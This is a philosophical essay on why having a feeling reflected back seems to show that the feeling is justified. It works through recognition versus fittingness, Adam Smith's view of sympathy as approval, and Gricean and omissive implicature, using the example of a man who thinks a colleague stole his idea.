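# Why having a feeling reflected back seems to confirm that it is justified

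## Recognising a feeling and judging whether it fits the facts

Reflection, sometimes called mirroring, means repeating or paraphrasing a feeling someone has just expressed. Counsellors learn to do it, friends do it without being taught, and chatbots now do it for many people. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of U.S. adults, and more than one in eight adolescents and young adults, use large language models for mental health support. Someone whose feeling is reflected back can come away feeling both understood and right, but the reflection only supports the sense of being understood.

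A man writes to a friend or a chatbot, "I'm furious, my colleague stole my idea." The colleague presented the idea at a meeting. She may have taken it from him or come up with it on her own months before, and the listener can't know which. The listener could reply in any of four ways.

Suppose a man thinks a colleague took his idea, and a listener says to him, "You're furious." Naming a feeling like this is the simplest kind of reflection, and it commits the listener only to the claim that the man is furious. If it later turned out that the colleague had worked the idea out alone, the listener would have nothing to take back.

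When a listener tells an angry man, "You're furious that she stole it", the reflection includes what the anger is about. This makes it harder to tell whether the listener is only recognising the feeling or also judging that it fits the facts. The listener may mean only to complete the description by including the theft as the man sees it. But "he regrets lying" takes for granted that he lied, which linguists call a presupposition, and "furious that" seems to work the same way. "You're furious, but she didn't steal it" makes sense, while "you're furious that she stole it, but she didn't" sounds odd. So the listener has probably treated the theft as a fact without asserting it, though we do sometimes let a speaker talk from another person's point of view. "You're furious because you think she stole it" is safer, but many people would hear doubt in it.

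When the listener replies "Anyone would be," he or she is legitimising the feeling, that is, telling him that it makes sense. The reply is about how people in his position would feel. It doesn't mention the colleague or specify whether the idea was actually stolen. Anyone whose idea had been stolen would be furious, and so, very likely, would anyone who merely believed it had been.

Saying "She did steal it" is endorsement, which means agreeing with his account of what happened or who is to blame. The statement is false if she didn't steal it. It also doesn't mention his feelings, and a listener could say it without knowing what they were.

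People use "validation" for all of this, so the word needs defining whenever it comes up. Chi and colleagues built a coding scheme that separates some of these meanings. They had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, once with no persona, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for nine behaviours. One of these, "emotional validation", means describing the user's feelings as understandable. Two others are agreeing with the user's view of what caused what and agreeing with the user's moral framing of other people. A factor analysis, which groups behaviours that rise and fall together across replies, put emotional validation in a soothing cluster and the two kinds of agreement in an endorsing one. The correlation between the clusters was .04, close to zero. Each soothing behaviour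 appeared in at least 80 per cent of replies, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40 per cent.

So a model can recognise a feeling without saying that it fits the facts, and often does. But the scheme makes fewer distinctions than the four replies do. It counts a reply only if the reply presents the feeling as understandable, so it doesn't separate naming a feeling from legitimising it. The numbers also describe only what the model wrote, not how a furious man would take it.

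### Empathic accuracy

Empathic accuracy is how correctly a listener identifies what another person thinks or feels. It is part of cognitive empathy. Zaki et al. (2008) contrast cognitive empathy, the ability to understand someone's internal states, which researchers often measure as accuracy, with affective empathy, in which a perceiver shares the emotion he observes. A person can have cognitive empathy without affective empathy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry, someone infers that a woman is sad because he knows she has been diagnosed with depression and knows what depression is like. This counts as cognitive empathy even if he feels nothing himself.

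Around 1990, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure how accurately people infer someone else's thoughts and feelings. Hodges and Kezer (2021) used this method in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*. They filmed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East answering interview questions for about ten minutes each. Each man then watched his own recording, paused it wherever he remembered having had a thought or feeling, and typed what it had been. The researchers cut the recordings into clips that ended at those moments. Then 326 White American undergraduates watched clips of four of the men and, after each clip, typed their best guess at what the man was thinking or feeling. At least three coders compared each guess with the man's own report and rated it from 0 (different content) to 3 (the gist is there and nothing is wrong). The average rating, divided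 by 3, gives a score between 0 and 1.

The students' mean score was .09, which is low even compared with earlier studies, though the test was hard because they were guessing the thoughts of a stranger from another culture. Paying attention to the man's words helped. Students whose guesses stayed closer to what he was saying aloud did better, and the advantage grew when he was saying what he thought. Hodges and Kezer describe earlier experiments with similar results. People who only heard a recording did about as well as people who saw and heard it. People who only read a transcript did worse than either group, but better than people who had the picture without the words.

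The man with the stolen idea has said explicitly what he feels, so "You're furious" is about as accurate as a reply can get, whether it comes from an old friend or from a program that has only his typed sentence. Because a listener can give this reply from his words alone, it is very weak evidence that the listener has thought about the colleague at all.

Ickes's method scores a perceiver's guess against the person's own report, and nobody checks the report against the situation. Suppose the man paused the tape and typed that he was furious with her for stealing his idea. A perceiver who guessed exactly that would get a 3, whether or not she had stolen it. Another perceiver, who knew that the colleague had thought of it first and so guessed "upset about a coincidence", would get a lower score because of what he knew.

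The report used as the answer key may itself be wrong, since he typed it after the event and might have called his feeling fury when it was closer to humiliation. Correcting that mistake would give us a more accurate description of his feeling, but we would learn nothing about her.

### Appraisal and fittingness

Whether his anger fits the facts depends on what she did, while a listener's guess about it only has to match what he feels. An emotion contains an appraisal, or reading of the situation, which in his case is something like "she wronged me". Different readings of the same event bring different emotions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* gives the example of two people who lose their jobs, one of whom is angry and the other overjoyed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports Aristotle's definition of anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied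 by pain, over a real or imaginary slight to oneself or someone close. Anger at an imaginary slight hurts as much as anger at a real one, and a listener can recognise it just as well.

Not all theorists agree that emotions represent the world in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion describes a minority view that fear presents a thing as something to be escaped, without representing it as dangerous. The entry notes a problem for this view: people still ask whether a frightened person was really in danger, or whether an angry person was really slighted. They can ask this without first settling what emotions are.

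Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its appraisal of its object is true. Contempt is fitting if its object is in fact contemptible, and fear is fitting if its object is fearsome. The usual reference is "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), in which Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson treat fit in an emotion as the counterpart of truth in a belief. Yao (2023) sets out this analogy in *The good fit* before disputing what they do with it.

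An emotion can fail to fit the facts in kind or in degree, which D'Arms and Jacobson call shape and size. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, gives an example of each. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape, because the spider isn't the sort of thing that fear fits. Manic glee at finding a lollipop is too big. An emotion can also be too small. Someone who feels only a twinge of fear on learning that a hurricane is about to wipe out his hometown, with his family in it, is underreacting, and Fritz argues that feeling nothing would be unfitting for the same reason.

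If the colleague had the idea independently, the man's fury has the wrong shape because she did him no wrong, though disappointment at having been beaten to it might fit very well. If she did take something from him, but only one phrase on one slide, then some anger fits but fury is too much. So even someone who gives the fourth reply, "she did steal it", isn't saying that his feeling is fitting as it stands, because the theft more or less settles whether the feeling has the right shape but not whether it has the right size.

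### Useful, acceptable, reasonable

Three other questions about an emotion are easy to run together with fit.

Whether an emotion is useful is a separate question from whether it fits the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who wants to return used goods without a receipt and rages at the clerk until the clerk gives in. The anger got him what he wanted, though nobody had slighted him or even appeared to. Conversely, an employee's anger might be entirely fitting and still ruin his standing with his manager.

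Another question is whether the emotion is morally acceptable. D'Arms and Jacobson's "The Moralistic Fallacy" describes the mistake of inferring that a feeling is inaccurate because it would be wrong to have it. Perhaps a widower ought not to grieve because his grief will harm his children, but that doesn't mean his wife's death isn't sad. Perhaps nobody ought to laugh at a certain sexist joke, but it may still be funny. Likewise, someone who tells the man that anger is petty has given him no evidence about the colleague.

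Yao thinks D'Arms and Jacobson have overreached. She grants that the grief and joke inferences are mistakes, but denies that every moral assessment of a feeling works that way. She defends an older, broadly Aristotelian view that nobody comes to feel in the right ways without also seeing the right things and being devoted to them. On this view, calling an emotion fitting endorses it morally as well as epistemically. D'Arms and Jacobson had considered using the virtuous person as a standard of fit and rejected the idea. Their counterexample is a warrior facing a battle that must not be lost, who does best to feel no fear even though the battle is fearsome. Judging by the review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they still hold that virtue provides no standard of fittingness.

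This dispute affects the man's case less than it may seem. "Stole" is a moral word, so whether his anger fits depends on a moral judgement about what she did. Yao disagrees with D'Arms and Jacobson about whether a moral judgement about his feeling angry can also affect whether the anger fits. On either view, a listener who has correctly identified his anger has not yet shown that it fits.

The last of the three is whether the emotion is reasonable on the evidence the person had. D'Arms and Jacobson call this warrant, and others call it subjective fittingness. A swimmer who sees a realistic replica of a shark moving alongside him, steered by harmless marine biologists, has every reason to be afraid and is in no danger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms his fear is warranted and unfitting. The man could easily be that swimmer. Say he described the idea to his colleague over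 lunch on Thursday and saw it on her slides on Monday. His anger is then warranted, and it stays warranted even if a notebook in her desk shows that she had written it all down the previous spring. (If he sees the notebook, believes it, and is still furious with her for stealing, he has lost the warrant as well, and his anger no longer coheres with his beliefs.)

It is easy to say "anyone would be" when a person's evidence warrants the feeling. Given the lunch and the slides, the remark is quite likely true, and a listener can make it honestly without knowing about the notebook. But the man asked himself whether she stole the idea, and a remark about what anyone would have felt on his evidence can sound very like an answer to that question.

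### How accuracy and fit come apart

Since accuracy concerns the man's state and fit concerns the colleague's conduct, all four combinations are possible. In every cell below he is furious.

| | She took the idea, and fury fits | She had it independently, and fury does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **The listener identifies the feeling** | "You're furious." Correct about him, and he has cause. | "You're furious." Just as correct about him, and she did nothing wrong. |
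| **The listener misidentifies the feeling** | "You sound worn out." Wrong about him, though he has every reason to be furious. | "You sound worn out." Wrong about him, and his fury is misplaced as well. |

In both cells of the top row, the reply has the same wording and is equally accurate, so he can't tell from it which cell applies to him.

Recognising a feeling and judging whether it fits the facts are logically independent, but in practice they may well occur together. Hodges and Kezer note that people guess at other minds partly by using generalisations about how most people feel in a given situation, such as sad when someone close to them dies. A listener who infers the feeling from the situation in this way is partly judging what would fit, and will often be right, because people's feelings often do fit. Someone used to such listeners might reasonably take an accurate guess as a small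 sign that the feeling was the expected one. The inference is much weaker when the speaker named the feeling and the listener only had to repeat it.

Some richer notions of empathy also include a judgement that the feeling fits the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of empathy proper includes some appreciation of the emotion as an appropriate response to the other person's situation, at least when that person is not there to be seen. Ickes's scoring does not include this judgement. If the man hears "you're furious" as empathy in the richer sense, he hears that his anger is appropriate as well as that it has been correctly recognised.

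There are several explanations for why having a feeling reflected back seems to confirm that it is justified. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith argued that to share another person's feeling is already to approve of it, so a listener who seems to share someone's anger also seems to approve of it. In the study of conversation, the explanation is that a listener who repeats an accusation without objecting conveys agreement without stating it (an implicature). Psychologists point to naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, which leads people to expect that anyone who really understood them would agree. Clinicians who distinguish levels of validation, from plain reflection up to telling someone that the feeling makes sense, hold that a reflection need not endorse anything. If they are right, the confirmation comes from something the speaker or hearer has added to the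 reflection.

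## The view that to share a feeling is to approve of it

The oldest of these explanations comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. He thought that anyone who notices that he fully shares another person's feeling approves of it. If he was right, a furious man who sees that his friend shares his anger can correctly conclude that the friend thinks it justified.

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, published in 1759, opens with this argument. By "sympathy" he means fellow-feeling with any emotion, including joy and anger as well as sorrow, so the word is closer to what people now call empathy than to pity.

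### How the spectator comes to approve

Smith starts from the fact that we cannot feel another person's feelings directly, even if our own brother is on the rack. We have to imagine ourselves in his place, and doing so produces a weaker version of what we would feel there. So the friend who hears about the stolen idea imagines describing his own idea to a colleague over lunch and then seeing it on her slides.

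The friend's feeling comes mainly from the situation, and much less from seeing the other man's emotion. The evidence is that we sometimes feel something the other person doesn't. We blush for someone whose own rudeness doesn't embarrass him. We pity a person who has lost his reason, though he is laughing and singing, and we even pity the dead. We can't have copied these feelings from the people we feel them for.

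The friend can then compare his own feeling with the man's. If the two feelings match, the man's anger seems to him just, proper and suited to its object. If he finds that he would only have been mildly annoyed, the anger seems excessive. He makes no separate decision about whether to approve. Smith writes that to approve of someone's passions as suited to their objects "is the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize with ...".

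He defends this by comparing feelings with opinions. If the argument that convinces you also convinces me, I approve of your conviction, because I can't share your opinion and disapprove of your holding it. Likewise, he thinks someone who laughs at the same joke as I do can't very well deny that my laughter was proper. He also thinks we can judge other people's feelings only by our own, so I judge your resentment by my resentment, just as I judge your eyesight by mine.

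This kind of approval is close to a judgement of fit. Smith distinguishes whether a feeling suits its cause, which he calls propriety, from what good or harm it tends to do, and he complains that the philosophers of his day had mostly considered the latter. His comparison also covers both ways an emotion can fail to fit, in kind and in degree. If my animosity goes beyond what my friend's indignation can match, my friend disapproves of the excess.

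The argument is about a listener who shares the feeling, but "You're furious" only names it. A friend who says this heatedly is probably angry too, but one who says it calmly may not be. So the argument can explain why a reflection sounds like approval, but only when the man takes it as a sign that his friend feels the same way.

### Why we want company in our resentments

According to Smith, nothing pleases us more than to find that other people share our feelings. He considers two explanations for this pleasure and thinks neither is enough.

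Some philosophers of Adam Smith's time traced every sentiment to self-love, and said we are glad when others share our feelings because we expect their help. But the pleasure comes instantly, and over things too trivial for help to matter. A man who makes a joke is mortified as soon as he looks round and sees that nobody else is laughing.

Smith concludes that the agreement between two people's feelings is a pleasure in itself, because the pleasure can't always be explained by one person's feelings making the other's livelier. That explanation works for pleasant feelings. When we've read a book so often that it no longer amuses us, we can still enjoy reading it to a friend, because his surprise revives ours. But livelier grief is only more painful, and yet people in grief want company even more than happy people do. Telling someone about a misfortune relieves them even though it renews the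 sorrow and brings on more tears.

Smith thinks we want this agreement most when we are resentful. He says we care far less whether our friends like the people we like than whether they are angry with the people who have wronged us. His reason is that love is pleasant and can sustain itself, while resentment and grief are painful and need consolation. The man would hardly mind if his friend never came to like one of the man's favorite colleagues. But they would probably quarrel if the friend went on having cheerful lunches with the woman the man believes stole his idea.

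That makes a friend's agreement harder to interpret, although Smith doesn't say so. A friend who expects a quarrel if he stays calm has a motive for getting angry that has nothing to do with what the colleague did. The motive will be strongest when the man most wants to know whether he is right.

But Smith also says that a spectator's feeling is nearly always weaker than the original, because he keeps remembering that the injury didn't happen to him. The injured man knows this and longs for complete agreement. His only hope of getting it is to lower his anger to a level the spectator can go along with. To do that he has to imagine how his situation looks to someone else, and this calms him. It calms him more in front of an acquaintance than in front of a friend, and more still among strangers. So a friend who is angry, but less angry than he is, gives him some information about whether his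 fury is too large for what happened, which he doesn't get from a listener who repeats the word "furious" without softening it.

### Approval without the feeling

Smith himself raises the most obvious counterexample, in which we seem to approve of a feeling without any sympathy. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and someone tells us that his father has just died. We immediately approve of his grief, but we may well feel nothing, because we knew neither of them or because we are busy and don't stop to picture what he is going through.

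He replies that we know from experience how much sorrow such a loss normally brings, and that we would share it if we took the time to consider the man's situation fully. We approve of his sorrow because we are aware of this "conditional sympathy". Similarly, someone in a solemn mood can think a joke funny without laughing, because he recognises it as the sort that usually makes him laugh.

This keeps a link between approving and sharing but gives up the simple version of the claim, because approving of grief no longer requires feeling any, only knowing that we would. If we know this from a general rule about bereaved sons, we can approve of this son's grief without imagining anything about him. The rule is very reliable for a death, because the death we have been told about is what merits the grief. A rule is less reliable for the man who thinks his idea was stolen. "People whose ideas are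 stolen are rightly furious" is a good rule, but it applies to him only if she stole the idea.

### The feeling without approval

People can also share a feeling without making any judgement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emotional contagion, as when someone starts to panic merely because the crowd around him is panicking. He needn't know that the crowd caused his panic, and he experiences it as his own.

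Since Smith requires the spectator to observe that the feelings match, a person who simply catches a crowd's panic hasn't yet approved of anything. But he may then notice that everybody feels as he does. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, reads Smith as holding that what matters is recognising the shared feeling, however the spectator came to have it. On that reading, he now approves of the panic. This seems wrong, because he could just as well think that they are all being ridiculous.

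Smith's partial answer is that little feeling passes between people by contagion alone. A smiling face cheers us up, but when we see someone in distress, our first question is "What has befallen you?", and we don't feel very much until we hear the answer. Anger spreads by contagion even less. If we see a man raging and don't know why, we can't imagine ourselves in his position, but we can easily imagine being the person he is raging at, so we tend to take that person's side. This view may be too optimistic, since anger can spread through a crowd.

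I think a better answer is available in what it takes to share an emotion at all.

The friend shares the man's anger, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense of empathy proper, only if his emotion has the same object as the man's. Agitation that he picks up from the man's voice isn't yet anger at the colleague for taking the idea. To feel that anger, he has to consider what she did. Morton, in *Empathy and Imagination*, distinguishes feeling what another person feels from reacting suitably to that person's situation, and says that someone can do either without the other. Smith's claim is plausible only when the listener's feeling is a reaction to the situation.

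### Hume's objection and his rival account

David Hume, whose own moral theory also depends on sympathy, objected to Smith's claim that sympathy is always agreeable. He argued that sharing a painful feeling, such as grief, ought to be painful.

Smith answers that the spectator has two feelings, a reply Sayre-McCord quotes and considers reasonable. One is the sympathetic passion, which is unpleasant if the original is. The other comes from noticing that the two passions coincide. This second feeling is always agreeable, and approval consists in it. So the friend's anger on the man's behalf isn't itself approval, and the friend approves only when he notices that his anger matches the man's.

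Hume explains both sympathy and approval differently from Smith. In Sayre-McCord's account, sympathy for Hume turns our idea of another person's feeling into a feeling of our own, and Hume compares people to strings "equally wound up", where the motion of one passes to the rest. Smith gives much more weight to how we imagine the other person's circumstances. For Hume, moral approval is a faint kind of love for a person. We feel it because some lasting trait of character, such as benevolence, tends to benefit or please that person or others, and sympathy lets us share their pleasure.

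On Hume's account, the friend could share all the man's anger and still disapprove of him for being quick-tempered, because his temper makes everyone around him miserable. Only Smith treats sharing the anger as a way of approving of it. Sayre-McCord doesn't decide between them, but he stresses that both distinguish what people happen to approve of from what merits approval. For Smith, a feeling merits approval if an impartial and well-informed spectator would go along with it.

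Smith says that someone who applauds us for things we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". Something similar applies to anger. Suppose a man's friend is angry on his behalf, having heard only the details that suggest a colleague stole his idea. If the colleague had written the idea down months earlier, she didn't steal it, and the friend is angry on behalf of someone in a different situation.

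### Understanding a feeling without approving of it

The contemporary philosopher Olivia Bailey accepts Smith's description of how we imagine our way into other people's feelings, but not his conclusion that sharing them fully means approving of them. In *Empathy with vicious perspectives* (2021), she imagines settling down to watch television when a friend rings to remind her that she had promised to help with a house move. She is frustrated because the couch looks inviting and the favour looks like an imposition. She thinks of everything she has done for this friend and overlooks what the friend has done for her. She knows that she ought not to see it this way, but her frustration still makes sense to her because it matches how the situation looks.

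In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) calls an emotion intelligible when it reflects how things appear in this way, whether or not they are so. Someone who imagines her evening and feels the pull of the couch can appreciate at first hand why the frustration seemed right. Bailey calls this direct grasp of why another person's emotion is intelligible "humane understanding". It doesn't require thinking that the emotion fits.

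People sometimes want empathy without approval. Bailey points out that we can want someone to empathise with our envy of a competitor even when we think the envy is wrong, so we can't be looking for endorsement. But she grants that we sometimes do want agreement, and that getting someone to see things in the same emotional light may be a first step towards it. The man with the stolen idea could easily want both empathy and agreement without distinguishing them.

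Bailey also distinguishes understanding an emotion from finding it predictable. Suppose her friend replied that she couldn't see the appeal of the couch once there was a promise to keep, but that she would expect frustration. Bailey would reasonably be disappointed. Similarly, someone who tells the angry man that "anyone would be" may only be predicting how people behave, or may have imagined the lunch and the slides and felt the anger rise. He would find the second much more comforting, but it still wouldn't settle whether the colleague stole anything.

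It may also be possible to approve of a feeling without sharing it. A note in *Empathy with vicious perspectives* allows that a person could approve of an attitude he can't make intelligible to himself. This is a harder case for Smith than the stranger in mourning, because the spectator may be unable to share the feeling however long he thinks about it.

Bailey's main concern is a puzzle about good people. She takes from the philosopher John McDowell the idea that a virtuous person has no temptation to resist. Such a person could see an unguarded pile of pears at a market and not be tempted to pocket one. If empathy uses our own emotional dispositions, a virtuous person won't feel that temptation in imagination either, and so can't fully empathise with someone who does. Morton had already argued in *Empathy for the devil* (2011) that decency limits our capacity to empathise with people who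 do atrocious things.

Sofroni (2025), in *Empathy and virtue*, asks why people who strive for virtue should worry that they can't empathise with a flawed reaction, such as a fear of mice. Bailey answers that virtuous people respond to what others need, and people can need empathy even when their outlook is somewhat bad. Her example is an employee who knows he should report a dangerous manufacturing process but is in agony over losing his salary and his colleagues' friendship. Hearing that a confidant can't see any attraction in staying silent would make him lonelier.

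### Whether the listener could have failed to go along

If some people can't share some feelings, then it is informative when they do. Justin D'Arms gives a reason to expect such failures in "Empathy and Evaluative Inquiry" (2000), in a passage that Engisch and Langkau (2024) quote in *Empathizing across sensibilities*. Suppose you are thick-skinned and quick to laugh, and you try to simulate the reactions of someone who takes offence easily. You may be able to predict that a joke will irritate him, but D'Arms doubts that you can become irritated along with him, because simulation depends on your own sensibility, meaning your dispositions to feel.

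This makes the listener's feeling partly independent of the speaker's. If a thick-skinned friend imagines the lunch and the slides and gets angry, the man has some reason to think his anger isn't just touchiness. He has less reason to think so if the friend is as touchy as he is.

Engisch and Langkau think that people can empathise across much larger differences than this suggests. They attribute to Nir Ben-Moshe and Antti Kauppinen the demanding view that empathising with an emotion includes judging that it reflects the situation correctly. Bailey requires only that the empathiser find the emotion intelligible. But in later work she argues that even this is impossible when sensibilities differ. Someone who admires rhythmic gymnastics for its grace, for example, can't find a hockey fan's excitement intelligible, because the shoving that thrills the fan doesn't look admirable to her.

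Engisch and Langkau reply that people share much of their emotional response, and that individual sensibility only modifies it. A gymnastics fan can respond to the speed, control and technique in hockey. They also argue that she can imagine the admiration as part of the exercise, instead of picturing the game and waiting to see what she feels. Someone who dislikes peppermint ice cream can imagine liking it in much the same way. She doesn't endorse the evaluation, because she only imagines it and knows that it isn't hers.

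The reply is most convincing for tastes. Engisch and Langkau themselves say that we are less willing or able to imagine finding a despicable action permissible, and anger at a colleague is a moral emotion. But the man's friend can share his anger without imagining a different morality, because he already thinks that stealing ideas is wrong. He only has to imagine that the colleague stole one. Even if the friend has seen her notebook, he can imagine the lunch and the slides as the man experienced them, feel the fury, and still judge that she did nothing wrong.

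This seems to be a clear counterexample to Smith's claim, unless he can say that the friend imagined the wrong thing. Sayre-McCord notes that Smith describes more than one way of imagining oneself in another's place. When I console you for the death of your only son, I imagine being you, with your character. When I pity someone who has lost his reason, I imagine his condition while keeping my own reason. If the friend takes on the man's beliefs and temperament, he will become furious almost regardless of what the colleague did, and the match shows only that the fury follows from the beliefs. If he keeps his own knowledge and temperament, he probably won't feel the same fury, because he has the notebook in mind. Smith's claim is defensible if the friend keeps his own judgement, but it fails if he sets it aside, because a listener who is very good at doing that can share a mistaken anger as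 easily as a justified one.

So the man is right to hear approval when his friend has considered the case for himself and might not have shared the anger. But that approval is based only on the facts the friend had, and how much it should count depends on how readily the friend shares anger that turns out to be misplaced.

Hearing approval in the same words is a mistake if the speaker hasn't tried the case. A friend can say "You're furious" while thinking about dinner, or because he wants to avoid a quarrel. The man can't tell from the sentence alone whether his friend has tried the case, but he may be able to tell from the rest of the conversation, for instance if his friend asks when the colleague started working on her slides, or says that he would have been annoyed but not furious. Whether a chatbot ever does anything like trying the case is a separate question.

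## The view that reflecting without objecting implies agreement

On this view, people hear agreement when a listener reflects their feeling without objecting to what they said. Suppose a man says that a colleague stole his idea, and his friend replies, "You're furious." Friends usually speak up when they think someone is making a serious mistake, so the man may take it that his friend sees no mistake. He can hear agreement in the reply without supposing that his friend is angry too.

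### How speakers convey what they don't say

The philosopher H. P. Grice made the first systematic study of cases in which a speaker means something other than what the sentence means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Alan understands that she won't be there, though her sentence doesn't mention the party. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. Barb has lied if she doesn't have to work, but she has only misled Alan if she does have to work and is going to the party anyway.

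By the same standard, a friend hasn't lied if he says "You're furious" while privately thinking the colleague did nothing wrong. But if his reply conveyed agreement, he has misled the man.

Grice thought that hearers can work out implicatures because conversation is normally cooperative. Speakers try to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, which usually means being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Barb's remark about work would be irrelevant unless work kept her from the party, so Alan concludes that she isn't going. More generally, the hearer reasons that the speaker must believe some further thing if he is cooperating, that the speaker knows the hearer can see this, and that the speaker has done nothing to stop the hearer from thinking it. People mostly do this without noticing, but Grice held that it must be possible to spell out the reasoning.

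In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises the student's English and his regular attendance at tutorials but doesn't mention his ability in philosophy. Anyone reading it will conclude that he is no good at philosophy, even though the letter doesn't criticize him. The absence of an objection therefore doesn't always convey approval.

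### What an omission conveys

The philosopher Eric Swanson argues in *Omissive Implicature* (2016) that people can imply things by not speaking. In some contexts, someone who doesn't say something conveys that they didn't have sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. This often happens when others expect an apology or objection and don't get one.

An omission conveys very little on its own, because it leaves open why the speaker lacked sufficient reason to say more. Swanson borrows a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra, in which a man on a crowded subway car shouts abuse at an Arab woman. The other passengers stop talking and stare, but nobody interferes. They may agree with him, think he has a right to say it, or be afraid of him. Their silence conveys only that something kept each of them from objecting.

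Hearers can often conclude more than this, but what they conclude depends on the context. Suppose a sign-writer who knows the rules tells a visitor, "Prayer is permitted here", without saying whether it is required or optional. The visitor will probably conclude that prayer isn't required, because the sign-writer didn't say it was. But by the same reasoning he could conclude that it isn't optional, and so that he has to pray. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Swanson thinks hearers solve it by considering what it would be useful to convey, what would be surprising, and what would be polite. For example, when a nurse tells a patient "You can come in now", the patient understands that he has to come in. The nurse avoided "You have to" because it sounds pushy.

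When the friend says "You're furious", he likewise neither agrees that she stole it nor expresses doubt. Whether the man concludes that his friend agrees or disagrees with him depends on whether he notices the missing doubt or the missing agreement. So anyone who thinks that reflection implies agreement has to explain why the missing doubt would be more noticeable.

One possible reason is that hearing a doubt would have been more useful to the man than hearing agreement. He already believes that she stole the idea, so he loses little if his friend silently agrees. If his friend has doubts, the man needs to hear them before he accuses her in front of their manager. But politeness supports the opposite conclusion, because doubt is unpleasant to express and agreement is easy. A tactful friend might well keep a doubt to himself, but would have no obvious reason to keep quiet about agreeing.

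Omissions can also add up. Swanson points out that philosophers who wrote at length about human rights but never about colonial conquest conveyed that conquest was less important, even if no particular book had to discuss it. Similarly, a friend who says only "You're furious" on the first evening hasn't left out much, but if the man brings it up every week until Christmas and his friend never asks whether she might have had the idea first, the man has better reason to think his friend has no doubts.

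Several friends can mislead one another this way. In another of Swanson's examples, everyone at a restaurant table wants hot sauce, but nobody wants to send the waiter on a special trip. The longer they all stay quiet, the more each assumes the others don't want any. If the man tells his story to a group, each listener may keep a doubt to himself because nobody else seems to have one.

Grice might not have counted any of this as implicature, since his definition mentions only people who say something or make as if to say it. Tamburini, in *Saying (Nothing) and Conversational Implicatures*, proposes a definition that includes meaning something by saying nothing. A reflection fits Grice's definition more easily, because the friend does say something. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, separates literal silence from saying one thing while staying silent about another,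 and "You're furious" is an example of the second.

Swanson thinks that people can implicate things by accident, so the friend could have conveyed agreement without meaning to. Others may prefer to say that the man only took him to be conveying it, which the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls audience-implicature, as distinct from utterer-implicature. Klieber uses this distinction in *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* to analyse silences that people misunderstand.

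### The inference, line by line

Here is how the man might reason if he spelled out every step.

1. I told him that she stole my idea and that I'm furious.
2. He said that I'm furious, and he raised no doubt about the theft.
3. He knows enough about what happened to have doubts if there are grounds for them.
4. He cares about me, and it is his place to tell me if I'm wrong about her.
5. He had no stronger reason to keep quiet just now.
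6. So if he doubted that she stole it, he would have told me.
7. So he doesn't doubt it.
8. So he agrees that she stole it.

The assumption that the friend knows enough probably fails most often. The friend wasn't at the lunch where the man described his idea, and he has never seen the colleague's notebook. He has no grounds for doubt because he has hardly any information, so his lack of doubt is no evidence about the colleague. A chatbot that has only the man's typed account knows no more than this friend does, whether or not a machine can implicate anything. It would be different if the listener had worked with the colleague all spring and seen her drafts.

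It may not be the listener's place to object. The man's hairdresser might suspect that there is another side to his story, but few people would expect her to say so. The same goes for a new member of his team, who has to work with both people involved.

Objecting may also be unkind at that moment. If the man has come straight from the meeting and is still shaking, a good friend might wait until tomorrow to ask about the colleague's drafts, because his reason to wait is stronger than his reason to speak. Swanson's phrase "all things considered" allows for this, since the friend lacked sufficient reason to raise his doubt. But the friend still has the doubt, and the man is wrong to conclude otherwise.

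The last step doesn't follow either, because someone who doesn't doubt a claim may have no opinion about it. The friend may have been paying attention to how upset the man was and never considered whether the accusation was true.

Derivations like this one warrant caution even where every assumption holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grice's method yields many implicatures that don't exist. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" often implicates that not all of them do, and the usual explanation is that he would have said "all" if he had believed it. By the same reasoning, he should implicate that it isn't true that several athletes smoke, because "several" is also more informative than "some", but hardly anybody means that. The derivation looks convincing for "all" because we already know what such speakers mean.

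Grice also required that the remark would be uncooperative if the speaker lacked the further belief. The friend's reply can be cooperative without that belief, since he could be showing that he is listening or giving the man an opening to go on. The eight lines therefore show how the man could reasonably come to think that his friend agrees, but they don't prove that his friend conveyed agreement. They also don't prove that the man reasoned this way. He might have felt confirmed for some other reason and come up with the argument only when someone asked him to explain.

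### Words that contain the accusation

A reflection can also convey agreement through its wording. "You're furious that she stole it" seems to take the theft for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "know" and "regret" among the words that trigger implicatures by their meaning alone. Someone who says that Jack knows 51 is prime implies, falsely, that 51 is prime. "Furious that" isn't on the list, but the colleague couldn't comfortably answer yes or no to "Is he furious that you stole his idea?", because either answer would seem to admit the theft.

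A listener can avoid this with a conditional. "If she stole it, then of course you're furious that she stole it" doesn't imply that she did, because the theft is part of the condition. Adding "and that makes sense" to the plain version doesn't have the same effect. In "You're furious that she stole it, and that makes sense", the second "that" refers to his fury, so the listener legitimises the feeling while still treating the theft as settled.

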